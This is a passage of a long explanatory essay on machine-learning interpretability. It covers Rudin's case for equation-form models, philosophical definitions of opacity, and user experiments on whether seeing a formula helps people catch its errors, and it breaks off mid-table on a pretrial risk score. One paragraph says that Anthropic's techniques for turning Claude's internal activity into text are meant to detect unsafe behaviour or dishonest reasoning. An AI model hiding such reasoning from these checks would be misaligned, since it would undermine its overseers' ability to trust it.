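All of these comparisons use tables with meaningful columns, such as age or creatinine. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) says that deep learning leads in computer vision but has no lasting advantage on most other problems. Rudin's later explanation is that images aren't noisy in her sense. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving without being limited by chance variation in the outcome.

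Raw inputs are also a problem. A greyscale X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million inputs, and the brightness of one pixel has no medical meaning. If the patient moves slightly, the brightness of most pixels changes although the diagnosis doesn't. A formula over pixels can do very easy tasks. Rudin and Carlson show one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones by giving negative weights to the left and right sides of the picture, where a zero has ink and a one usually doesn't. But no short formula over raw pixels can find a tumour that might be anywhere in a scan, and no short formula over raw words can summarise a patient's notes.

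A model can still use an equation for part of its calculation. For example, a network could measure a tumour's diameter, and a published formula could combine the diameter with the patient's age. Doctors could then read the formula and check the diameter against the scan, but they could not check how the network calculated it.

For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers to stored examples, then add up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. The final sum is easy to follow and is the calculation the model actually uses. But a network still computes how similar two heads are, so a reader can see which example the model matched but not why.

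The more common approach is a heat map of the areas that most affected the output. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one photograph of a dog. Even so, a map can reveal a gross error. A network for detecting pneumonia had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, not the state of the lungs. Rudin accepts that even an explained black box would have exposed this.

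Language models are even harder to explain, and researchers have become less ambitious about doing so completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now works on narrower safety problems where it can test a method on current models. One reason was that Anthropic had found that adjusting a model's internal activity worked better than more elaborate techniques.

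Anthropic has also trained its Claude model to translate its internal activity into ordinary text. Its researchers found a kind of workspace inside Claude whose contents don't appear in the model's output. The company says its plain-language techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. But the translations are post-hoc explanations, so Rudin's objection applies to them. A fluent sentence about a network's internal activity can still be wrong, and there is no short formula to check it against.

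## Whether interpretability belongs to the model or to the reader

A liver specialist can read the MELD equation and say why a patient scored 22, but most patients can't, because they don't know what creatinine is or what a logarithm does. The equation is the same for both, so it seems odd to call MELD itself interpretable. But interpretability also depends on the model, since no amount of medical training would let the specialist make sense of the 55,000 weights and constants in Guo and colleagues' liver network. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how to define the term, and the definition affects what a hospital would have to show before calling a model interpretable.

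### Interpretability as a matter of form

Rudin defines interpretability mainly by restrictions on a model's form, which can be checked without testing the model on readers. A visible form can also show what a model leaves out. The secret COMPAS score, for example, ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for seriousness themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. If the model were transparent, they could see that it has no term for seriousness.

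Her definition still refers to people. It covers models whose form makes them "useful to someone", and she prefers few inputs because people can handle only about five to nine items at once. If people could handle fifty, a formula with forty inputs might count as interpretable.

Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, asks which features of a model's form help people understand how its output depends on its inputs. In a linear model, raising an input by one unit changes the output by the same amount for every patient, so someone who knows an input's effect on one patient's score knows its effect on everyone's. In a decision tree, how the model treats patients under 65 may reveal nothing about how it treats those over 65, so a reader has to start with the layout of the whole tree.

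A GAM keeps part of the linear model's advantage. Ageing from 60 to 70 adds the same amount whatever the patient's blood pressure, but it may add more than ageing from 40 to 50, so the reader needs to look at the curve for age. Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, can also multiply inputs together. An invented term might be:

extra points = 0.1 × (years over 60) × (days of fever over 3)

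Each bracket is zero for anyone below its cut-off. A 70-year-old with five days of fever gets 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2 extra points, while a 50-year-old gets none however long the fever lasts. A reader can plot this term as a surface, but no simple plot can show a product of four such brackets.

Räz concludes that models become harder to interpret as they gain inputs, grow in size, become less linear or let more inputs interact. These factors don't combine into a single scale. A small decision tree may let four inputs interact and still be easy to read, because each step is a yes-or-no question. Räz accepts that people understand linear models and trees in different ways, but denies that this makes interpretability ill-defined. Mathematicians also use many methods of proof, but can still check whether a particular proof works.

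By Räz's account, the most interpretable model is one that gives every patient the same number. That model would be useless for deciding who needs a liver first, so interpretability can't be worth much on its own.

### Interpretability as a relation to a reader

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which for a calculation are roughly the steps that justify the result. It is essentially opaque if the nature of whoever is trying to follow it, human or not, makes it impossible to know them all. By this definition, Eurotransplant's liver score is opaque to a doctor who has only used the online calculator, and may stop being opaque once the doctor reads the manual.

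Beisbart (2021) objects in *Opacity thought through* that Humphreys doesn't say what counts as a relevant element. If the liver network's whole calculation counts as one step, and its output is 0.21, the doctor already knows the result of every step. If each multiplication counts as a step, the doctor knows almost none of the results, but it isn't clear why all of them would be relevant.

Beisbart also considers Durán and Formanek's proposal that a process is opaque if no one can check it by hand. The liver network does well on this test, since someone with a calculator, spending ten seconds per weight, could check one patient's prediction in about 150 hours. They would then know that 0.21 was the correct output, but still have little idea why it wasn't 0.05. Beisbart therefore defines opacity as how hard it is for people to know and understand why an outcome arises. He suggests that when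 no reader is specified, "opaque" can mean opaque to someone of average ability.

Alvarado's *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021) argues that some opacity in machine learning doesn't come from people's limitations. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) leaves open whether users and engineers can't follow a language model's steps in real time because of a fact about the physical world or just because of a judgement that looking isn't worthwhile.

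Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that people need transparency to understand a model, but that transparency isn't enough. They use a formula from earlier work by Sokol and Flach:

explainability = reasoning(transparency | context)

The vertical bar means "given". Transparency is what people can see of the model, and context includes the reader's background and the situation. Reasoning is interpreting what is visible, which a person or a program can do.

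Suppose a clinic draws a decision tree in the order in which its staff ask questions, starting with age. The tree gives these invented risks of severe flu:

| | Weak immune system | Healthy immune system |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 60% | 10% |
| 65 or under | 55% | 5% |

Immune status changes the risk by 50 percentage points and age by only 5. But Sokol and Vogt cite a study in which people tended to pick the input at the top of a tree as the most important. A reader who did that here would choose age, even though every number needed to correct the mistake is visible.

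A program can do some of the reasoning needed to interpret a large decision tree, such as extracting a patient's path or finding a small change that would lead to a different result. It runs after training but uses the tree's own structure, so the explanation is true of the tree. This makes the distinction between interpretable-by-design models and post-hoc explanations less clear, but it doesn't weaken Rudin's objection to explanations from a second model that imitates the first.

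Practice also helps. Sokol and Vogt note that people learn to treat several familiar items as one, so the limit of five to nine items is less strict for an expert. But a reader-based definition is harder to enforce. If interpretability depended entirely on individual readers, a hospital would have to reassess its models whenever it hired new staff.

### A linear model on engineered inputs

Lipton argues that a linear model can be harder to understand than a network because of its inputs. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs that analysts have heavily engineered from the original data, while a network can often use that data almost unchanged. The linear model's training is still more predictable, but its inputs may no longer mean anything to a reader, in which case it loses decomposability.

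Here are four hourly heart rates for three invented patients:

| Patient | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Suppose large swings are dangerous, so B and C should both score higher than A. No linear formula over these four readings can score them this way. In every hour, A's heart rate is the average of B's and C's, so A's score must also be the average of theirs.

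An analyst can solve the problem by adding up the changes from hour to hour, which gives 0 for A and 120 for B and C. A linear formula with this single input works, and any nurse could understand it. But real records also contain trends and gaps. The analyst may calculate many such statistics and then compress them into a few composites, such as:

z = 0.6 × swings − 0.5 × trend + 0.6 × missing readings

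Each statistic is on a scale where 0 is typical. A patient with a value of 2 for swings and 0 for the others has a z of 1.2. So does a patient with a value of 2 for missing readings and 0 for the others, perhaps because the ward was short of staff. If the risk score is 3 × z, both patients get 3.6. A doctor who sees only z can calculate the score but can't tell whether the problem is the patient's heart or the ward's record-keeping.

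A small network could use the heart rates directly. For each of the three gaps between readings, one node outputs the size of any rise and another outputs the size of any fall. The six outputs add up to 0 for A and 120 for B and C. Each node has an obvious meaning, so this network is easier to understand than the linear formula over composites.

The example favors networks, because training rarely produces nodes this tidy. It shows only that a linear model can lose its advantage. Lipton cites research on clinical records in which linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks, which read data in sequence, only by giving up decomposability.

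Räz replies that engineered inputs affect how well people understand the world with the model, not how well they understand the model itself. The function 3 × z is clear as a function of z, even if z is an engineered input. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help a doctor who needs to know what is wrong with the patient.

Defenders of linear models can also say that inputs don't have to be this obscure. FICO, a US credit-scoring company, sorts figures such as debt ratio into ranges before using them in a logistic regression, and a borrower could still recognise them. A stricter answer is to count the engineering of the inputs as part of the model. A formula over z is then an equation-form model only if someone also writes out how to calculate z from the patient's chart. Including those steps may make a short formula long.

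### What people can do with a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) treats interpretability as a latent property, one that researchers can't observe directly. They can vary things that might affect it, such as the number of inputs, and measure what people are able to do. In the paper's experiments on apartment prices, a small model whose workings were visible helped people predict its outputs but didn't help them catch its mistakes.

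That split makes it harder to treat interpretability as a single latent property. If a change to a model improves simulatability but not error detection, a combined score would hide the lack of improvement in error detection, the ability a hospital cares about most. The results also depend on who takes part, as they did in Virgolin and colleagues' quiz.

Testing people is still the best protection against a false sense of understanding. Räz, who focuses on form, also wants understanding to be teachable and verifiable, for example as the ability to anticipate how the output will change. An inspector can predict from a model's form how well people will do on such tasks, but has to test them to check the prediction.

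### What interpretability is for

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether there is a black-box problem at all. Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that interpreting a model is only one possible way for people to get what they want. A court that wants to avoid racial bias, for example, could ask which method is best at finding bias, and that method might or might not involve interpreting the model.

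Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similar approach to medicine. Few doctors can explain how a CT scanner works, and this rarely matters. Grote argues that opacity is a problem only when it interferes with a purpose, and identifies two main purposes: helping hospitals judge whether a model will work outside its training data, and helping doctors decide when to overrule it. Researchers found, for instance, that many networks for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on text in the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A hospital that knew this would have good reason not to trust them.

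The philosopher Alex London argues that hospitals could instead test models as they test drugs. Doctors use some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. Grote replies that a drug's effects usually carry over to similar patients elsewhere, whereas a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. At a hospital in Thailand, a model couldn't grade many eye photographs because of poor lighting, although it had outperformed specialists during development. Trials also measure average benefit, but a doctor has to decide whether to trust a particular prediction.

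These are good reasons not to rely on a single trial, but they don't favour equations as much as Grote suggests. An equation can also fail at a new hospital, and no one could have discovered the bad lighting by reading a formula. The asthma rule from the pneumonia project is a better argument for reading a model, because a trial could have exposed the danger only by sending asthma patients home.

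Grote favours interpretable-by-design models but doubts that regressions or decision trees can replace the best networks in tasks such as reading scans. For those tasks, Grote prefers networks with some interpretable parts, such as one that compares the edges of a breast lesion with stored examples. That network's AUC was about 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. Grote acknowledges that researchers still needed to test whether this design reduces diagnostic errors.

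The philosopher Elanor Taylor applies the purpose argument to the proposed right to an explanation of automated decisions. Taylor thinks the kind of explanation people want may be impossible to extract from these systems, and recommends judging them by their outcomes instead. This could work well for a regulator reviewing thousands of decisions, but good average outcomes are of little use to a defendant who thinks one decision is wrong. Lipton says an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if it contains claims that someone could show to be false. A short equation does this well, because a defendant who can see that the score counted four previous arrests can produce records showing three.

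### Short equations in science

Scientists often want an equation to help them understand why something happens. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, complain that researchers who search for equations confuse interpretability with sparsity, meaning a short formula made of familiar functions. They list 16 papers that do this, only two of which also require a known physical meaning.

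One of their thought experiments involves a beam with one end fixed and a force pushing on the other. With invented constants, a program might find:

displacement = 2 × force − 0.1 × force²

Suppose a formula predicts that a beam's displacement is 10 when the force is 10, but only 7.5 when the force is 15. An engineer knows that pushing harder won't straighten the beam, so the formula must be wrong for large forces. Suppose the same formula instead predicts a student's exam result from hours of study. The drop could be an error, or the student could be exhausted. The formula is equally short in both cases, but the engineer can find the mistake because engineers know how beams behave.

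Kepler's laws of planetary motion were short and accurate, but no one could explain them until Newton derived them from his theory of gravity about 70 years later. Rowan and Doostan therefore call a model interpretable only if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills an empirical gap in a theory derived from them. By this definition, a complicated formula for the energy stored in a stretched material is interpretable, and so is a large neural network that calculates the same energy, although Rudin would call that network a black box.

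MELD would fail the definition because its weights came from patient data, not from a theory of liver disease. Rowan and Doostan intend the definition only for the physical sciences, where they think safety and trust aren't the main concerns, so it can't settle what a hospital should use. Their point about background knowledge applies to medicine, though. They also see a use for short equations that nobody understands yet, because a later theorist has a better chance of deriving them.

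### Combining the model and the reader

Most of these positions are compatible if interpretability is a relation between a model and a reader. The model's form limits what anyone could learn about its calculation, and how much a particular reader learns within that limit depends on their training, time and purpose. "MELD is interpretable" is then shorthand for a more specific claim that researchers can test, for example that a transplant doctor with two minutes and a calculator can work out which lab result added the most points.

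Barceló and colleagues' theorems support the claim that interpretability depends partly on the model's form. If finding the smallest change that flips a network's decision is too hard for any computer, it is too hard for any person, however well trained. The beam example supports the claim that interpretability also depends on the reader, since someone who knows the subject can see an error in the formula that others may miss.

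The relational view needs two qualifications. What a reader could learn depends on their tools as well as the model, because software can plot a curve or pick out one path through a tree. The limit on what they could learn also applies only to the model's calculation, not to everything they can conclude from it. For example, a doctor can still discount a high MELD score for a patient on warfarin.

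On this view, Rudin and Humphreys don't really disagree, because she describes forms that people can learn from and he describes what a particular person knows at a particular time. Lipton's dispute with people who prefer linear models is then about which inputs the reader recognises. Räz is mostly answering a different question from Rowan and Doostan, since he asks how a model calculates and they ask why the world behaves as it does.

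The relational view doesn't settle how much accuracy a hospital should give up for a model its doctors can read, or whether money would be better spent on trials. Grote thinks this may depend on values. Some people will prefer a model that performs brilliantly in certain conditions but can fail badly, while others, including Grote, will prefer one that is more stable and easier to understand.

Scholars also disagree about whose understanding matters. Grote wants doctors to explain models to patients, because interpreting the statistics would burden patients too much. Sokol and Vogt want explanations that people without technical training can use directly. Relying on an expert is harder to justify in court, where a defendant has a stronger motive than the judge to find a mistake in the score.

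## Experiments on understanding and error detection with lay participants

Advocates of equations claim that people who can see a formula will understand it and notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested both claims, mostly on members of the public, who are easy to recruit online in large numbers. People can often work out what a short formula will predict, but there is much less evidence that seeing it helps them catch its mistakes.

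### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area. The model was a linear equation, and the smaller of its two versions used only two of those facts:

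price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. The apartment sold for $925,000. The larger version kept the same three numbers and added weights for the other six facts.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight inputs and either visible or hidden coefficients. The fifth group had no model. Predictions were rounded to the nearest $100,000, and the two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded figure for all but one of the test apartments. Any difference between the four groups therefore came from how the model looked on the screen.

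Participants practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of twelve more apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers expected. But people who saw all eight coefficients were worst, behind even the groups who saw no coefficients.

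On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula gave estimates about as far from the model's predictions as people who used the hidden eight-input model did. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Following the model more closely would have helped, because on average it was more accurate alone than the people using it. People who saw the short formula still rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale.

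### An apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments tested error detection. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. One of the two was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-input formula priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

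3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The formula would price the same apartment at $816,000 with a single bathroom, so anyone who could see the formula could tell that the extra bathrooms added the other $700,000.

Yet people who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who didn't. All four groups with a model also gave higher prices than the group without one. The results for the real apartment were less clear. Seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's price, but a further analysis found that those who saw them made larger errors. The people with no model came closest to the actual sale price.

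A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York's prices had confused people. The results were nearly the same.

No one ever sold the three-bathroom apartment, so its true price is unknown. But it is hard to believe that buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom home, and the low sale price of the two-bathroom apartment supports this doubt.

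### Guessing first

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This let the researchers measure reliance as the **weight of advice**:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Suppose someone first estimates $600,000, the model predicts $1,000,000, and the person revises the estimate to $800,000. The weight of advice is 200,000 / 400,000 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the person ignored the model and 1 if they adopted its prediction. This measure separates people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the model, which the distance between the final estimate and the prediction does not do.

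The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one. Describing the hidden model as a human expert also made no significant difference.

This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the unusual apartments about as well as people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that the people who saw coefficients did better than those who saw them in the first two experiments, possibly because guessing first made them look carefully at each apartment. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the amount of practice, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to guess first or not.

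In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Someone who could see the formula might have guessed $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment. People who couldn't see it tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout. If final estimates drift towards the number on the screen, an effect called **anchoring**, then being good at simulating the model could make people worse at correcting it.

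Asking people to guess before they see a model's prediction may also work less well if they use the model regularly. In a pilot, participants saw the model's prediction for one apartment before making a first guess about the next. Those with the two-input formula soon made first guesses close to the predictions they had yet to see, probably because they had learned its coefficients. This helps when the formula is right, but a doctor who has used a formula for years may no longer have an independent first guess to check it against.

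### Pointing out the unusual cases

The fourth experiment removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so they couldn't anchor on that guess. It had 800 new participants and used only the two-input model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. It tested the three-bathroom apartment again and added one with only 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a red message about these apartments' unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

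Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected both prices less, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the message, people corrected the prices more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the cause was information overload, meaning that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. This would also explain why, in the first two experiments, the visible eight-input model came last on guessing its predictions, following them and pricing ordinary apartments. But the two-input formula has only three numbers to take in, and the researchers didn't measure what people looked at. The formula may instead have made the high price seem justified, because people could attribute it to three bathrooms at $350,000 each. A warning could help in either case.

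The researchers suggest that software could flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and hide the model's workings until someone asks to see them. These measures would also work with a network. However, the message in the experiment was unusually helpful because the researchers already knew which combination of inputs the formula handled badly. A hospital would need a way to find such combinations, and a general warning that a patient is unusual might not tell a doctor what to check.

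### What these results say about equations

These experiments test the effect of letting people see the coefficients of a linear model. They can't show whether people do better with an equation than with a network, because the hidden model was also an equation, with its coefficients covered up. A network given the number of bedrooms might have learned that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom home, leaving no error to catch. It might also have made stranger errors that no one could have anticipated.

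The test of error detection was also narrow, because it used only three apartments, all of which the model overpriced for the same reason. People who distrusted every high price would have appeared good at catching errors. Participants received a flat fee, so mistakes did not reduce their pay. The eight-input formula also gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to offset its overlap with the number of bedrooms, and some participants may have taken that weight for a mistake.

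The researchers themselves did find the fault by reading the formula. They designed the unusual apartments after noticing how much the model added to the price for a bathroom, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for a weakness and had time to do it, while participants were pricing one apartment after another. The results are evidence against relying on the person handling each case to catch errors by looking at the formula, but not against having someone examine the formula before anyone uses it.

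### A comparison with real black boxes

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko et al., 2022) compared simple models with a random forest on two prediction tasks. The first was which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The second was which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which ones to inspect.

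The experiments used four displays: a linear regression with its formula, a decision tree with its diagram, a random forest with SHAP explanations, and a random forest without them. All four ranked the inputs by overall importance. Each participant used one simple model and one forest, predicting each model's output for one pupil or house and naming its most important input. The 168 people in the school study worked in education, and the 168 in the housing study worked in property rental and leasing, so they had some knowledge of the field.

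The simple models had no significant advantage on either question in either study. People were best at predicting the forest's outputs, without SHAP in the school study and with SHAP in the housing study. They also rated the simple models as more confusing.

People often misread the tree diagrams in the way Sokol and Vogt warn about, choosing the input at the top of the tree, or one at the end of a branch, as the most important, although the instructions indicated otherwise. In the housing study, 30 people shown the tree chose living area, 24 chose the area above ground, 20 chose the house's grade and 2 chose its view. With the linear formula, 71 of 84 people chose grade. A formula with visible weights seems to show well which input matters most to a model. People did relatively poorly when they had to use the formula to predict a single output, which Bell and colleagues attribute to the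 formula describing the whole model instead of the case at hand.

About a third of responses indicated confusion. In the school study, confused people were much worse at predicting outputs, except with the forest shown without SHAP explanations, which gave them little to read. People who weren't confused did best, and Bell and colleagues think the extra information helped them. An average over both groups could hide a benefit for some people.

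These results don't show that a forest is as easy to understand as an equation. Each person predicted only one output per model, and a guess had an even chance of being right. People could also have reached many of the answers by common sense. They knew from the ranking that first-year grades mattered a great deal, so they could expect almost any model to predict failure for a pupil with very low grades. The question about importance was also confusing, because it was about the whole model but was presented with a single pupil or house. Bell and colleagues also didn't test whether anyone noticed a wrong prediction.

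### Where simple models did better

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people could work out what decision trees and logistic regressions would output, and what would happen if an input changed, but struggled to do so with neural networks. They found decision trees easier than logistic regressions.

Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so the researchers suggest that people may struggle with models that have more than about 100 operations. They didn't test other kinds of models at that size because these would have taken up too much of the screen, so the difficulty could come from the number of operations or from the network's structure. If the limit is right, the original MELD equation is well within it, with nine operations. Guo and colleagues' liver network has about 55,000 multiplications and nearly as many additions,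 which is about a thousand times the limit.

The conflict with Bell and colleagues' results is smaller than it looks, because following a network's arithmetic is much harder than predicting a yes-or-no output from a ranking of inputs and some common sense. A person might easily guess that the liver network would rate a very ill patient as high-risk, but have no idea why it gave 0.21 for someone less ill. High-stakes decisions often depend on cases like the second patient's.

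### Weights or rules

A developer who needs a readable model still has to choose its form. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared the weights of a linear formula with the rules of a decision tree, using 340 participants and 27,600 trials. They trained small neural networks with six inputs each to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous and wines as high or low quality, then approximated each network with a linear formula and with a tree. Some participants saw the weights, some the rules and some a mixture.

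People first predicted the network's outputs, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. They then tried to reverse an output by changing a single input. To stop people from relying on what they knew about mushrooms or wine, the researchers labelled the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2". These were the significant differences between weights and rules:

| Task | Correct with weights | Correct with rules |
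|---|---|---|
| Predict mushroom outputs with the explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Predict wine outputs from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Reverse a wine output | 43.6% | 26.8% |

The better form depended on the data. Wine quality had a more linear relationship with its inputs, which suits a weighted sum. The mushroom data were less linear, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. The tree's rules were harder to remember than the weights. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine, while hiding the weights made no significant difference.

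Before the main study, 24 students thought aloud while using the explanations. Some roughly multiplied each input by its weight and added the results. Others noticed only which inputs were high and whether their weights were positive or negative. One student who tried the arithmetic found decisions hardest when the total was close to zero, where a small error changes the answer. So people may use a shortcut that fails in borderline cases, even if they could calculate a formula's output exactly.

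The number of weights, three or six, made no significant difference. That seems to conflict with the apartment experiments, where people did much worse with eight visible coefficients than with two. The results may differ because of who took part. The researchers excluded nearly half of their recruits, another 300 people, for failing a short comprehension test. Those who remained were probably better than average at reading such displays, but a hospital can't exclude half of its staff.

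Both forms were post-hoc explanations of a network. The researchers chose cases in which the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who followed it perfectly would still have got one prediction in ten wrong. When participants changed inputs, they created new cases on which the explanation and the network might disagree more often. Their low scores on that task may therefore be partly due to errors in the explanations. An equation that makes the predictions itself doesn't have this problem, so the study may understate how well people can reason about one.

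### Reading curves

With a GAM, people can read each input's contribution from a curve instead of calculating it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing the curves helps. It asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Everyone learned that the model was off by 80 bikes on average, but only about half saw its curves.

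Some participants had to accept or reject the model's predictions, while others could adjust them. Being allowed to adjust the predictions made people more willing to use the model. Seeing the curves did not significantly affect whether people used the model or how accurate they were, although those who saw them made slightly smaller errors.

Sixty-eight people predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of them could see its predictions. This suggests that some people can improve on a model's predictions, at least when they can see them. But the researchers didn't include deliberately difficult cases, so we can't tell whether people noticed particular errors or simply made helpful adjustments.

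Neither the apartment formula nor an ordinary GAM can make the effect of one input depend on another. Developers can fix this by adding a heat map for each important pair of inputs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead proposes using several curves for the same input. In a model of bike rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. Moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 rentals on a working day and raises it by 134 on a day off.

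In a small test of the two displays, 25 people answered 54% of questions about the hour correctly with the curves and 34% with the heat maps. The researchers didn't vary the order of the displays, so practice could explain some of the difference, and they didn't include a black box for comparison. But even the 13 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning answered only 31% correctly with the heat maps, compared with 65% with the curves. Both models are interpretable by design, but that didn't guarantee that people could read them.

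### Predicting well without understanding

A person can also predict a model's outputs correctly for the wrong reason. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people jagged lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line had either an added peak or an added valley, which determined its class, and a heat map highlighted that feature. The task involved no equation, but it distinguished the ability to predict a model from the ability to say how it works.

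When the heat maps highlighted the right place, people predicted 69% of the outputs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Only 14 of the 51 people in this group could say afterwards what pattern the AI used. Across the study, some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern.

Accuracy fell to 54% when the area highlighted by the heat maps overlapped the true one by only 70%. This supports Rudin's worry about explanations that only partly match a black box, since a mostly correct explanation was almost useless here. Once the heat maps contained errors, people's ratings of the explanations also no longer reflected how well they predicted. A hospital that asked its staff whether they understood such explanations could therefore get a misleading answer.

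### Nonlinear formulas

Most of the formulas in these experiments were linear, but symbolic regression also produces ratios, powers and sines. There is little direct evidence on how people cope with these, apart from the survey in which Virgolin and colleagues tested how well people could read generated formulas. One older study addresses a similar question.

In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data for classification* (2012), participants wrote formulas such as 2 × log(z) + √x with a tablet pen and rated how hard each was to interpret. They rated long and nested formulas as harder, and formulas made of a few compact blocks as easier. Together, the depth and size of a formula and the number and size of its blocks predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.96.

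Those ratings show what people find difficult to read, but someone can copy a formula correctly without knowing how it behaves. Neither study asked people to make a decision with a formula or to spot a wrong prediction. An unfamiliar formula might make people more cautious about its outputs, or it might overload them more than the apartment formula did. The existing experiments can't show which is more likely.

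### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared and what it asked people to do:

| Study | Comparison | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | A linear equation with visible or hidden coefficients | Predict its outputs, estimate prices, correct errors |
| Bell and colleagues | Simple models and a random forest | Predict one output, name the most important input |
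| *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* | Simple models and neural networks | Work out outputs and the effects of changes |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Two explanations of the same network | Predict outputs, reverse them |
| Bohlen and colleagues | A GAM with visible or hidden curves | Decide whether to use it, predict rentals |

Simple models did best when people had to work out an output and the model was small enough to follow. They lost this advantage when people could answer from a ranking of the inputs, or when there was too much to read. Only the apartment experiments tested people on predictions chosen because they were likely to be wrong. In those tests, people who could see the formula did worse or about the same.

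Simulating a model and catching its errors also require different knowledge. A person can predict that the apartment formula will give $1,516,000 with only the formula and some arithmetic, but to see that this is too much, they also need some idea of what the apartment is worth, which they can't learn from the formula. They can see from the formula that the bathrooms account for most of the price, but this helps only if they already doubt that bathrooms are worth so much.

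Most participants in the apartment experiments had little of this knowledge. On ordinary apartments, people without a model were less accurate than people with one, so deferring to the model was usually sensible. A New York estate agent might have rejected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment at once, and might have used the formula to explain why it was wrong. Bell and colleagues recruited people who knew something about schools or property, but gave them no errors to find.

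## Experiments with doctors, judges and other professionals

The apartment-price experiments used members of the public, and few researchers have tested whether professionals catch more of a model's mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used novices, and only two used people who knew the subject or worked with AI.

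### A points score for judges

The best evidence on professionals at work comes from American courts. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return, called a signature bond in Wisconsin, or to require a cash deposit. To help with this decision, dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a published risk-scoring tool. Its nine inputs are age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal history. It scores the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

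These are the points for missing a court date:

| Factor | Points |
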